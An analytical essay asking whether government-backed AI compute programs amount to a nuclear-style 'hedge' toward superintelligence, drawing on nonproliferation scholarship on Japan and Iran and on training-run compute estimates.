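# Are National Compute Programs a Hedge Toward Superintelligence?

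## The claim and the background it needs

National compute programs are large efforts, backed or encouraged by governments, to build the data centers and secure the chips and electricity that artificial intelligence needs. On one reading, governments are building the computing capacity for superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) while saying they do not seek it, much as some states built uranium enrichment plants while denying any interest in a bomb. Nonproliferation scholars call the nuclear version hedging when a state deliberately keeps the option of a weapon open but stops short of building one. A government could hedge toward superintelligence without wanting it, as long as it wanted the ability to build it quickly if a rival started or circumstances changed.

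The comparison could apply to three kinds of program. Stargate is a privately financed data center venture in the United States, led by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with partners including SoftBank and Oracle. President Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025. East Data West Computing is a Chinese state plan to shift data processing from the crowded eastern provinces to data centers in the west, where land and power are cheaper. Sovereign compute funds, in countries such as Canada and India, spend public money to put AI computing capacity under national control or at least on national soil. The programs differ greatly in who pays and who decides, which matters because hedging is something a state does, and a president's support alone doesn't turn a company's business plan into a national strategy.

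### What compute is, and why outsiders count it

The glossary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on AI policy, defines "compute" as either specialized chips or the number of operations they perform. A FLOP is one such operation, a single addition or multiplication.

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. A training run produces a model. Over weeks or months, tens of thousands of chips process vast amounts of text, images and practice problems, and gradually adjust the model's billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' questions or carry out their tasks. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service produces billions of answers.

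The size of a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak operations per second, the share of that peak the chips reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, a hundred thousand chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 percent of it, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. On paper, twice as many chips would finish the same run in 50 days, so having more chips can look like a way to save time.

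Outsiders track compute partly because they can measure little else. A better training method may be a page of mathematics, and a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. A large data center, by contrast, stays in one place for years, where satellites can photograph it. It uses about as much power as a city and depends on advanced chips from very few suppliers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists satellite imagery, international inspections and mechanisms inside the chips among its options for oversight.

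The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, puts this year's spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion, or roughly 2 percent of US GDP. It estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. It also says that the worldwide buildout, on which companies and governments are together spending nearly $1 trillion, has "a single goal: building transformative AI." Satellite photographs can't show that goal, because a building full of AI chips can train a new model in spring and run office assistants in autumn while looking the same from above.

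Arms controllers have met this problem before. A 1989 US government assessment of START, the strategic arms treaty then being negotiated with the Soviet Union, distinguished between collecting information, evaluating whether cheating would matter strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that models how two countries might hold to a pause in AI development, mentions the assessment. Counting chips helps with collecting information but much less with evaluating whether cheating would matter.

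AI is harder to inspect than nuclear technology. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche and has observable infrastructure. Civilian and military AI, however, are deeply integrated and often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a state's economic and military secrets to tell them apart.

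Superintelligence also lacks the clear endpoint of a nuclear weapons program, where a device either detonates or doesn't. No agreed test marks its arrival, and no known number of FLOP guarantees it. Oscar Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that getting there a week before a rival wouldn't by itself bring supremacy, which depends on the gap in capabilities between the two sides. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr expects a thousand incremental steps, arriving unevenly across fields. If he's right, it's hard to define the point that a hedging state is stopping short of.

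### Sabotage abroad, chip factories at home

Much of the question's force comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation (keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists and other dangerous actors), and competitiveness.

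The deterrence part begins with a rival state racing toward superintelligence. If the state loses control of the system, everyone's survival is at risk, and if it keeps control, it may gain a military and economic advantage that no other country can resist. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the other great powers will find either outcome intolerable and so will disable the project before it succeeds, perhaps starting with covert operations to spoil training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centers. Each state holds back because it expects this response. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

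They claim that something like MAIM is already the default state of affairs, and that governments should work to make it more stable. Readers have sometimes confused these two claims. Delaney broke the first, descriptive claim into three steps, with China as the saboteur and the United States as its target. He gave about a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, about 60 percent that China would then act to prevent it, and about 60 percent that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these come to roughly 25 percent. The figures are one analyst's judgment, but he finds the strategic logic strong.

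Mazarr is more skeptical. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that it's hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's progress being good enough to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious threshold at which to strike.

If leaders did believe in MAIM, though, they would have a reason to hedge. Rivals might sabotage a bid for dominance, but a state that builds up its chips and power supply without making the bid can do most of what the bid requires while giving them less cause to attack.

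The competitiveness chapter starts from the premise that national strength will depend on how well a country adopts AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that militaries adopt AI-enabled weapons, including drones, and integrate AI carefully into command and control. They want states to build domestic capacity for manufacturing high-end AI chips, since Taiwan makes most of them and a crisis there could cut off supply. They would also make it easier for AI scientists to immigrate. Their other recommendations are legal and political, and include rules that give AI agents a duty of reasonable care toward the public and measures to keep societies stable as the technology spreads.

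The three authors made the chip argument to a general audience in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they called American reliance on Taiwan "a glaring vulnerability" and urged the United States to step up its own chip design and manufacturing. They presented this as a way to make the supply chain more resilient. There is also a longer-run economic reason. If AI comes to do most of the work that people do now, the amount of inference a country can run will matter to its economy roughly as much as the size of its workforce does today.

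Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are not calling for a race to superintelligence. They distinguish national compute programs from such a race by purpose and conduct. An "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" invites sabotage, while a chip factory in Arizona insures against a blockade of Taiwan. They also want states to distinguish acceptable AI projects from destabilizing ones, with help from AI-assisted inspections. The distinction is sensible in principle but hard for other countries to verify, because a factory that protects a country's chip supply also adds to the chips it could use for a training run, and that country knows its own intentions much better than others do.

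Delaney's survey of the debate includes the most serious objection to this part of the plan. The United States could increase its installed compute and the size of its training runs in steps too small for any one of them to prompt China to intervene. A policy of steady investment at home would look the same, whatever the motive. Delaney, who doesn't endorse every argument he collects, gives two replies. Vague red lines can still deter, as when NATO leaves unclear what a stray Russian jet would have to do to be shot down. A state can also show where its limits lie by starting with small acts of sabotage and escalating. These replies explain how a threat might work without a clear line, but not how to distinguish a state that is investing cautiously from one that is racing patiently toward superintelligence.

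Readers of the strategy already disagree about which it describes. Mazarr summarizes competitiveness as "ensuring that others don't get to superintelligence first." That reading seems stronger than the chapter's list of drones, chip plants and liability rules supports, but a planner in Beijing could read the chapter the same way, since an experienced American defense analyst did.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a US report on how a national effort might work, raises a similar suspicion about China, that its infrastructure spending could be a first move toward a national superintelligence strategy. It also treats America's dependence on Chinese data center components, and on chips from Taiwan, as a danger that should be fixed. A Chinese official could likewise justify building chip plants in China as a way to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

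Even a country that invests honestly in compute can alarm a rival, as *Agreements Have a Clock* helps show. It models two countries that agree to pause AI development while their compute keeps growing, which the agreement allows. If the country that is behind secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader had stopped. After a year of compliance it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74. These are outputs of a calibrated model rather than forecasts, and the direction matters more than the exact figures. Both countries can keep the agreement for two years and still end up with less than half the original warning time if one then breaks it.

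Leaders' beliefs may matter more than the hardware. Karl Mueller, in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, stresses that fear of a rival's breakthrough could provoke a preventive attack even if the breakthrough were imaginary. It could therefore do damage to mistake national compute programs for a hedge toward superintelligence, or to miss that they are one.

### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, the case for calling a national compute program a hedge goes like this:

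1. The program creates the capacity to build superintelligence.
2. With that capacity in place, the state could reach superintelligence in a short dash.
3. The state stops short of the dash on purpose.
4. It stops short in order to keep the option, and not for some other reason.

The program is a hedge in roughly the nuclear sense if and only if all four conditions hold. A program that fails any of them is not necessarily safer than a hedge.

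Capacity is the part that money can buy, but only up to a point. Even the United States, which has most of the world's large clusters, relies on Taiwan for most of its AI chip fabrication and packaging. A country that imports its chips and rents its models from foreign companies has an even weaker claim to holding an option, no matter how many data centers it opens, because its suppliers could cut off access without consulting it.

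The short dash is much harder to establish. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* defines breakout time as the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities, probably in violation of agreements or monitoring. Analysts can work out this figure for a nuclear bomb from known quantities of uranium and centrifuges, but they can't do the same for superintelligence because nobody knows how to build it. The length of the dash depends heavily on whether AI systems could speed up AI research so much that each software improvement hastened the next, with no new hardware. The paper's glossary calls this a software-only intelligence explosion. If it is possible, a state could begin its dash with the chips it already has. Otherwise, the state might have to wait for new power plants or new ideas.

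Restraint is harder to identify with superintelligence than with nuclear weapons. A state that enriches uranium and then declines to assemble a weapon has visibly held back, but a state without superintelligence may lack it only because it doesn't know how to build it. Evidence of restraint would be a government that could have taken a further step, such as a much larger training run, and chose not to.

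Motives other than hedging could explain a national compute program. A government may be openly pursuing superintelligence rather than stopping short of it. Companies may be building for customers. Officials may want jobs and a domestic industry, or they may fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off. A hedge also requires someone in power to take superintelligence seriously enough to want the option of pursuing it. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and care as much about applying and spreading AI as about the models' raw capability. Delaney adds that skepticism about whether today's language models will scale to superintelligence appears more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Both observations make a Chinese hedge less likely, though a small group of planners could still be pursuing one.

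### What governments have declared

No government appears to have declared a strategy of building the capacity for superintelligence while deliberately stopping short of it. This is weaker evidence against hedging than it seems, because a state that was hedging would have good reasons to keep quiet.

The American case doesn't fit even the first half of the claim very well. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its July 2025 AI Action Plan (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). A race for AI leadership is not quite the same as a declared pursuit of superintelligence, but it is far from the careful denials of a state with a uranium enrichment plant. Mazarr and Agachi (2025) surveyed existing AI strategy documents in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*. They were still trying to establish what an American strategy for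 superintelligence would require, and they offered six archetypes to choose from.

The closest thing to a written hedging strategy comes from outside government. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), both of RAND, warn against an all-out race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of task. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, continue its technical progress and keep its long-term options open. This is a recommendation to the US government rather than a description of its current policy.

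## What hedging means in nuclear nonproliferation

"Keeping one's options open" can describe almost any cautious policy. Nuclear scholars needed a narrower term because many more countries have explored building a bomb than have built one. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) counts some thirty states that explored nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts only ten that have ever obtained them. Some of the rest gave up entirely, while others kept their fuel plants, laboratories and physicists without making their reasons clear.

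Ariel Levite named this behavior "nuclear hedging" in *Never Say Never Again* (2002). He placed it between pursuit, when a state is working to get the bomb, and rollback, when it is giving up the effort. He defined hedging as a national strategy of "maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain, a viable option" for acquiring nuclear weapons fairly quickly, based on the state's own technical capacity to produce them within several weeks to a few years. Bowen and Moran quote the definition in full and build on it in *Living with nuclear hedging* (2015).

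### Levite's definition, clause by clause

The words "national strategy" exclude a company that builds useful equipment for its own reasons and a lone minister or scientist who wants a bomb. They don't require a signed plan. Levite and Dalton say that hedging comes mainly from choices officials make as a program develops, and that those choices may never be formal or explicit. They also warn that a country's leaders may disagree or change their minds, and that a nuclear program can easily outlast the people who started it. An outsider therefore has to judge whether a series of decisions, made by different people over decades, amounts to a strategy.

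The definition includes "appearing to maintain" an option, so a state that is partly bluffing can still count as hedging. Rivals and allies can react only to what they believe about a country's program, so a convincing appearance may work as well as a real option. Sweden explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s and obtained American help for civil nuclear energy and a tacit promise of protection. Italy drew Washington's attention to the weapons work it was sharing with France and Germany, and eventually got a part in NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements. Levite and Dalton use both cases to show that a state can trade progress toward a bomb for something it wants more. But the option Levite describes must still rest on technical capacity, so a state that hints at one without any such capacity is not hedging.

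That capacity must also be "indigenous," meaning that nobody abroad can switch it off. The requirements for a bomb are well known: fissile material, a working warhead, a missile or aircraft to deliver it, and armed forces that can store, move and use the weapon. Levite and Dalton add a policy for holding back while staying ready to move. Analysts mostly track the fissile material because it is the main bottleneck and the easiest part to count. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs, assumes that a first-generation weapon needs 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The usual estimate of breakout time is how long a country would take to produce that much. This estimate can be badly misleading, because a country with enough uranium may have no warhead to put it in, and a country working in secret would presumably take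 longer than one working in the open.

Hedging states may be anywhere from several weeks to a few years from a bomb, and neighbors would treat a state at one end of that range very differently from a state at the other. Levite and Dalton therefore separate out the most advanced form of hedging, the nuclear threshold. A state at the threshold could have at least one device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it. A state that has already made a weapon's components but keeps them apart is past the threshold, since it could assemble them in hours or days. Levite and Dalton put India and Pakistan in the 1990s in this position.

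For superintelligence, the outer limit matters more than the inner zone. A state that would need ten years of research after deciding to build superintelligence does not have an option in Levite's sense, however many chips it owns.

### Latency with intent

Bowen and Moran shorten the definition to "latency with intent." Latency is the capacity alone. Pilat, in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, describes it as having many or all of the technologies, materials and skills needed for nuclear weapons without fully weaponizing them, and traces it to the dual-use nature of the atom. The same plant that enriches uranium for a power station can, with more work, enrich it for a bomb. (Levite and Dalton use "latency" more narrowly, for capacity that a state has built up without meaning to create a weapons option. The broader usage is more helpful for judging compute programs, because it leaves the question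 of intent open.)

Bowen and Moran credit Levite with explaining hedging, but point out that his study doesn't say how to identify it. An advanced fuel cycle shows high latency, and a state may have built it for entirely benign reasons. They propose looking at three kinds of evidence together:

- **The technical program.** Analysts compare its size and maturity with its stated civil purpose. They also look at what the state buys, what it conceals, and whether the military is involved.
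- **The national narrative.** What leaders tell their own public about the program, and what the public will accept, can show what the program is for and how far it can go.
- **Diplomacy.** Once other countries raise concerns, the state has to explain itself, and its conduct in negotiations gives some indication of what it is trying to protect.

Each kind of evidence is weak alone. A large program may be wasteful, a nationalist speech may be only rhetoric, and almost every government stalls in negotiations at some point. Bowen and Moran claim that the three together can reveal a purpose that none would show separately.

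In a footnote to their article, they assume that the hedging state is a non-nuclear member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Such members promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. This assumption matters a great deal for any comparison with AI because the promise gives outsiders a standard for judging a state's conduct. A member that hides an enrichment plant has broken a rule, and one that enriches far more uranium than its reactors can use can be asked to explain why.

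The treaty also leaves room to hedge. It doesn't define "manufacture," and a member can withdraw with ninety days' notice. Levite and Dalton say this was deliberate, since many countries would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the option of building it in an emergency. Superintelligence has no equivalent treaty. A government that backs a very large data center has made no promise about what it will train there, so analysts who want to apply Bowen and Moran's method to compute would need another baseline for what an innocent program looks like.

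### Hedgers, sprinters and hiders

Narang (2022) argues in *Seeking the Bomb* that a state's fear of being stopped, possibly by force, shapes how it pursues nuclear weapons. It can sprint, which means building the bomb openly and as fast as it can, pursue the bomb under the protection of a great power that will hold off attackers, or hide the program. It can also hedge, which means putting off the decision on whether to build the bomb.

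Narang divides hedgers into three types, which he calls technical, insurance and hard. A technical hedger acquires civil technology that would be useful for a bomb but does little or no work on the weapon itself. Argentina, which developed uranium enrichment in the 1970s and 1980s without deciding to build a bomb, is a plausible example. An insurance hedger wants a weapons option in case its protector abandons it or its enemies become much more dangerous. Japan is the obvious candidate, though a disputed one. A hard hedger has many pieces of a weapons program in place and mainly lacks the political decision to finish. Eric Brewer, a former counterproliferation director at the US National Security Council, puts Iran in this group in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026). Iran could produce weapons-grade uranium, had done theoretical work on warheads, was developing missiles,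 and had a mainstream debate about whether to build the bomb.

The word "insurance" can cause confusion. Narang's insurance hedger insures itself with the option to build nuclear weapons. A country that builds data centers so that a foreign supplier can't cut off computing for its hospitals and banks is also insuring itself, but its plans need not involve superintelligence.

Scholars of international relations also often use "hedging" to describe how a small state avoids choosing between great powers, for instance by trading heavily with China while relying on the United States for protection. A government that splits its chip orders between American and Chinese suppliers would be hedging in this sense. It might have no interest in superintelligence, so evidence of diplomatic hedging is not evidence of the nuclear kind.

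### Japan: the capacity without the plan?

The capacity to build nuclear weapons is not enough to prove hedging. If it were, Japan would be the clearest case. Levite and Dalton judge that Japan has had many of the technical capabilities for nuclear weapons since the 1970s and could probably develop the weapons within months. It can reprocess spent reactor fuel to separate out plutonium. But they find little public evidence that Japan has active plans for a weapons option.

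Hughes (2007), in *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)*, asked whether Japan's civil nuclear program was a hedge and concluded that it was mostly energy policy. Japan imports nearly all its oil, which has worried its officials for decades. When Hughes wrote, 54 nuclear units supplied 29 percent of the country's electricity. Reprocessing also served energy policy, because a country that recovers plutonium from its spent fuel and burns it in its reactors needs less fuel from abroad. Japan's Atomic Energy Commission set out this goal in 1956. Contracts with uranium suppliers required peaceful use, so diverting material to a bomb would have endangered the energy supply the program was meant to protect.

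Hughes also had trouble finding a group with any power that wanted the weapons option. Senior military officials had concluded that a Japanese bomb would not be in Japan's interest, even if the American alliance weakened. In a 1999 poll that asked what Japan should do if the alliance were dissolved or became meaningless, 7 percent supported an independent bomb. In 1998, 4 percent of members of parliament supported a bomb.

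But he also reports evidence for the opposite view. In 1969 a secret planning committee in the Foreign Ministry wrote that Japan would not hold nuclear weapons for the present, but should "always maintain the economic and technological potential to manufacture a nuclear device." An official who had worked on the paper told Hughes that the idea had significant support at the time, both in the ministry and in parliament. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato had told President Johnson a few years earlier that if the Chinese communists had nuclear weapons, the Japanese should have them too. Successive cabinets have held that Japan's pacifist constitution permits a small nuclear weapon for self-defense. The managers of the civil program promised to keep only as much plutonium as Japan needed, but they missed that target because of delays in building the plants to use it.

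Hughes calls this "institutional hedging." Leaders kept the legal barriers to a bomb low enough to overcome, while the engineers and energy officials who ran the nuclear program built it for electricity. He does not think the two together amount to a coherent national strategy.

That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but it depends heavily on what counts as a strategy. The Foreign Ministry paper is close to a written statement of hedging. Japan in 1969 was arguably hedging if that requires only officials who want the option and a program that supplies it. The case is much weaker if those officials must also have shaped the program, since Japan had chosen its route to plutonium thirteen years earlier. The stricter definition is better for compute programs, because almost any large government employs someone who has written a memo about superintelligence, and that alone shouldn't make the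 country's data centers a hedge.

### Iran: enrichment, denial and attack

Iran's technical program was much harder to explain as energy policy. By April 2015 it had installed some 19,000 centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in both reactor fuel and bombs. Yet Iran relied on Russia to build and fuel its reactors, including the next ones it planned. Bowen and Moran found that enrichment on this scale made little economic or technical sense. Iran also concealed undeclared facilities at Natanz and Arak until 2002, and later kept inspectors out of parts of the Parchin military site. In 2011 the IAEA described research relevant to weapons, coordinated by Iran's Ministry of Defence.

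They also noticed that before an interim agreement in November 2013, Iran kept its stockpile of enriched uranium below a red line that Israel had set. A government racing for the bomb would have had little reason to do this, so it is probably the best evidence in their article that Iran was holding back on purpose.

At home, Iranian leaders insisted that Iran, as an NPT member, was entitled to peaceful nuclear technology, and presented Western pressure as an attempt to keep the country backward. In 2004 they announced plans for 7,000 megawatts of nuclear power, and by 2007 the planned total was 20,000. Politicians of all factions supported civil nuclear progress, but Bowen and Moran found no comparable agreement on a military program. The regime could therefore rally the public around enrichment but would have been vulnerable if evidence of a bomb program had emerged. For this reason, Bowen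 and Moran saw hedging as the only weapons-related strategy open to the regime.

The diplomatic evidence is less conclusive. From 2002 to 2012, Iran repeatedly agreed to talks and then withdrew, or replaced one proposal with another, while its nuclear program advanced. Bowen and Moran read this as buying time. They acknowledge that Western governments also passed up chances to negotiate, including a 2003 Iranian offer of a "grand bargain" that the Bush administration dismissed. A country that simply valued its enrichment program and bargained hard over it might have behaved much the same.

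By Brewer's account, when the Hamas attack on Israel set off a regional war in October 2023, Iran could already produce enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb within weeks. Levite and Dalton write that uranium enriched beyond 20 percent has few legitimate peaceful uses, and Iran was enriching some to 60 percent. Iranian officials had long denied wanting a weapon, and often cited a religious decree by the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that banned it.

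At first the capability seemed to help. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said the country had already achieved deterrence without a bomb. Western diplomats told reporters that Washington had avoided formally censuring Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and again in March 2024, partly because it feared Iran would respond by expanding the program. In April 2024 Israel struck an Iranian consulate in Syria, and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's response, its officials began to threaten openly that they might build nuclear weapons, which Brewer says they had never done explicitly before.

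Over the rest of that year Israel crippled Hamas and Hezbollah, Iran's most important allied militias, and destroyed Iran's best air defenses. Brewer points out that Iran's public threats to build a bomb faded just as an attack on its nuclear sites became more likely. He infers that Iranian leaders had come to see the threats as inviting an attack. Meanwhile, American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian scientists working quietly on computer modeling, explosives and metallurgy that would shorten the path to a weapon. In June 2025 Israel attacked nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders. The United States joined and bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The strikes set the program back considerably, but Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent survived in deep tunnels. In February 2026 the two countries attacked again on a larger scale, this time to topple the government.

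Brewer concludes that Iran's threshold capability failed to deter the 2025 attack and helped to bring it about, because the program was advanced enough to frighten Iran's enemies and exposed enough for them to hit. He acknowledges that his evidence is limited, since he had to infer what Iranian leaders believed from their statements, press reports and conversations with foreign officials. He also gives weight to other causes. The Biden administration had urged Israel not to strike the nuclear sites in 2024, and the Trump administration approved an Israeli attack in 2025, so the same stock of uranium might have led to a different result under a different president.

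By 2025 it had also become hard to say whether Iran was still hedging. American and Israeli intelligence agreed that Khamenei had not authorized a bomb, so strictly speaking it was. But Israel's prime minister said a weapon could be a year or only a few months away, and a rival may not care much whether the order has been given when the bomb could follow so quickly. Being able to build a weapon quickly makes the option more valuable to a state, but it also makes it harder for rivals to believe the state is holding back.

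### What latency gains a state

Scholars have long disagreed about whether nuclear latency, the capacity to build a weapon without having built one, makes a state safer. Michael Mazarr, the RAND analyst who doubts that states could deter a race to superintelligence by sabotage, argued in the 1990s that "virtual nuclear arsenals" could still deter because their owners could threaten to arm. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach later found evidence that states with nuclear latency were less likely to become targets in international disputes. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, by contrast, argue that latency mainly brings risk, including a greater chance that other states will coerce the latent state or act preventively against it.

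Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* takes a position between these. Latency can strengthen a state's influence or cause instability, and Fuhrmann tries to explain when it does each. According to Brewer, he has three main requirements for success: the state must be able to produce fissile material, it must have a great deal at stake, and its program must not be unambiguously for weapons. The state can deter by threatening to build the bomb, by threatening to build it and then use it against an attacker, or by leaving the attacker unsure whether it already has one.

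Iran arguably met all three requirements, relied on the threat to build, and was attacked anyway. This is a serious problem for the theory, but one war can't overturn a pattern found across many disputes, and Iran was unusually weak in conventional arms by the time it was attacked. Tristan Volpe, who has compared inspections of AI with inspections of nuclear technology, offers a more specific explanation. He thinks latency works best as a bargaining tool at the point where a state can produce fissile material. Before that point, other states doubt its threats to build a bomb, and if it goes far beyond it, they doubt its promises not to build one.

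None of this determines whether a state is hedging, since a government can hedge even when doing so is unwise. But leaders who had watched Iran would have reason to be wary of boasting about a shortcut to any weapon. If they believed that a rival would sabotage a bid for superintelligence, they might be wary of boasting about their compute too.

### Are analysts seeing hedges that aren't there?

Hughes's case against a Japanese hedge can be turned into a general objection. People support big technical programs for different reasons. Ministries want budgets, engineers want to finish what they started, and politicians want impressive projects to open. Hughes cites research that explains France's bomb partly by national prestige, and Pakistan's nuclear choices by the military's dominance over politicians. An analyst who asks what strategy a finished plant serves will usually find one, even if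 nobody had it in mind when the plant was built.

Levite himself urges analysts to consider alternative explanations for the nuclear activity they observe and to seek better primary evidence, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of a chapter he published in 2019. In later work, he and Dalton observe that technical staff may push a program further than officials have authorized, in which case even an alarming capability may not reflect a government's intentions.

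The best reply is that the objection can be tested. Levite and Dalton suggest checking whether each activity fits its stated purpose in scale and timing, whether separate activities connect along a known route to a weapon, and whether the program has the ordinary features of a civil one, such as attention to safety and liability. Bureaucratic momentum may explain an oversized plant, but it is a poor explanation for uranium enriched to 60 percent with no reactor to use it, together with secret work on explosives. They add that motives can change, so a program that began as energy policy can later become a hedge without any new construction.

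The reply works better for Iran than for Japan. Reprocessing fits Japan's declared purpose, so Japan largely passes the tests. A hedge that stayed entirely within a believable civil program would pass them all, and evidence of it would have to come from documents and decisions. This is a problem for anyone studying compute, because AI has far more legitimate civil uses than enriched uranium, and almost any data center, however large, would suit at least one of them.

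### Five conditions for a hedge

The nuclear literature has no ready-made test for a national compute program. The five conditions below combine Levite's definition, Bowen and Moran's emphasis on intent, and the distinction Levite and Narang both draw between hedging and more direct ways of getting a weapon.

1. **State strategy.** People with authority over national policy have chosen the course, and their choices have shaped the program. The strategy need not be written down or public. A company's plan doesn't count unless the state has made it part of its own.
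2. **Domestic capacity.** The state could do the work with resources that it controls, and no foreign supplier could stop it by withholding something essential.
3. **Speed.** After a decision to go ahead, the state could reach the goal within a few years at most.
4. **Restraint short of the goal.** The state could take a further step toward the weapon, or toward superintelligence, and is choosing not to. Inability is not restraint.
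5. **The purpose of keeping the option.** At least part of the reason for building or preserving the capacity is to be able to make the dash later. Other motives can be present too.

The four premises for calling a compute program a hedge covered capacity, speed, restraint and purpose. State strategy needs separate treatment because private companies own so much of the world's compute, whereas governments, or firms they closely control, have usually run the sensitive parts of nuclear programs.

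The conditions here differ from the nuclear literature in two ways. Levite allows for a state that only appears to have a viable option. These conditions require an actual one, because nobody knows what a viable option for superintelligence would look like, and almost any government with a large data center could be said to appear to have one. They also omit Bowen and Moran's assumption of NPT membership. AI has no comparable treaty, so keeping the assumption would mean that no compute program could count as a hedge.

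Iran met all five conditions before June 2025, though its restraint was weakening. Japan clearly meets the capacity condition and probably the speed condition. On Hughes's evidence, it does not meet the strategy condition, and whether it meets the purpose condition depends on how much weight one gives to a 1969 ministry paper.

The list leaves out public denial, even though nuclear hedgers usually deny any interest in the bomb. An NPT member that admitted to wanting a weapons option would invite sanctions or worse, while a member that calls its program peaceful can keep most of the same equipment. But some states come close to advertising the option. Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's nuclear organization, compared the country's nuclear capabilities to the parts of a car on television in February 2024. He said Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, though each served its own purpose.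 Many South Korean politicians now call openly for "nuclear latency." A state that wants to deter an enemy or extract a promise from an ally has to let them know the option exists.

A country's denial that it wants nuclear weapons also doesn't show whether it is hedging, because countries with purely civil programs and countries hiding weapons programs make the same denial. A denial about superintelligence is even less informative, since no treaty makes one necessary, and a government that openly announced it was keeping the option to build it would still be hedging.

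## Whether compute puts superintelligence within a short dash

A stock of AI chips counts toward a hedge only if the state that controls it meets the conditions of speed and restraint. Both conditions are hard to check because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires, or what else.

In a dash, the state would reassign chips from their current users, carry out at least one enormous training run, and do whatever research and further training its best AI still needed to become superintelligent. More chips would help with every step. Only the training run's length can be calculated, and the calculation requires a figure nobody has.

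### Taking chips away from customers

Most of a country's AI chips are already in use. They are used to answer users' questions or train models for other companies, or are rented to a bank by a cloud provider. To put them all on one project, a government would need the owners' agreement or the legal power to override them. Engineers would then have to stop the existing jobs, load the training data, and get tens of thousands of machines to run the same software without constant failures.

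In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) propose measuring "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time from a political decision to use a country's computing for a national purpose until the capacity is ready. They point out that a country may have far more chips than its rival but have them spread too widely to be much help in a crisis. A rival with fewer chips and closer ties between its data centers and its military could move first.

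Some chips may also be unsuited to training. Manufacturers sell chips designed mainly for inference, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists it as an open question whether developers could use them effectively for training.

Reassigning chips from customers to capability research speeds up progress by less than the increase in research compute. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, describes a leading AI lab that spends 50 percent of its compute on making models more capable, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on customers. Giving the customers' share to capability research would increase that research's compute by 90 percent. But Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so the lab would move only about 38 percent faster. A country that had been spending just a tenth of its compute on capability research could roughly triple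 its pace by raising the share to 95 percent. The proportions are assumptions, and the diminishing returns matter more than the exact figures.

It would also be difficult to reassign the chips quietly. Millions of people would notice if their AI service disappeared.

### The length of the training run

With the chips in hand, the length of a run is:

t = C / (n × p × u)

Here C is the total FLOP the run requires, n is the number of chips, p is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and u is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice.

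A cluster of 200,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40 percent of it, performs 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second. It would complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days. A run ten times as large would take about two years, and one a hundred times as large would take about 20 years. A government that knows only how many chips it has can't tell how large a run superintelligence would require, or how long that run would take.

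More chips would shorten the longer runs. Pruet and colleagues estimate very roughly that the United States has more than five million AI processors, so the example's 200,000 are about 4 percent of the total. But C matters more than n, because its plausible values span a much wider range. They list the scale of computing needed to reach key capability thresholds as one of the main unknowns in international security. They also cite an economic model by the research group Epoch AI in which human-level AI could require a run 2,500 times larger than any so far. If the largest run so far were the example's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same 200,000 chips would need almost 500 years to complete that larger run.

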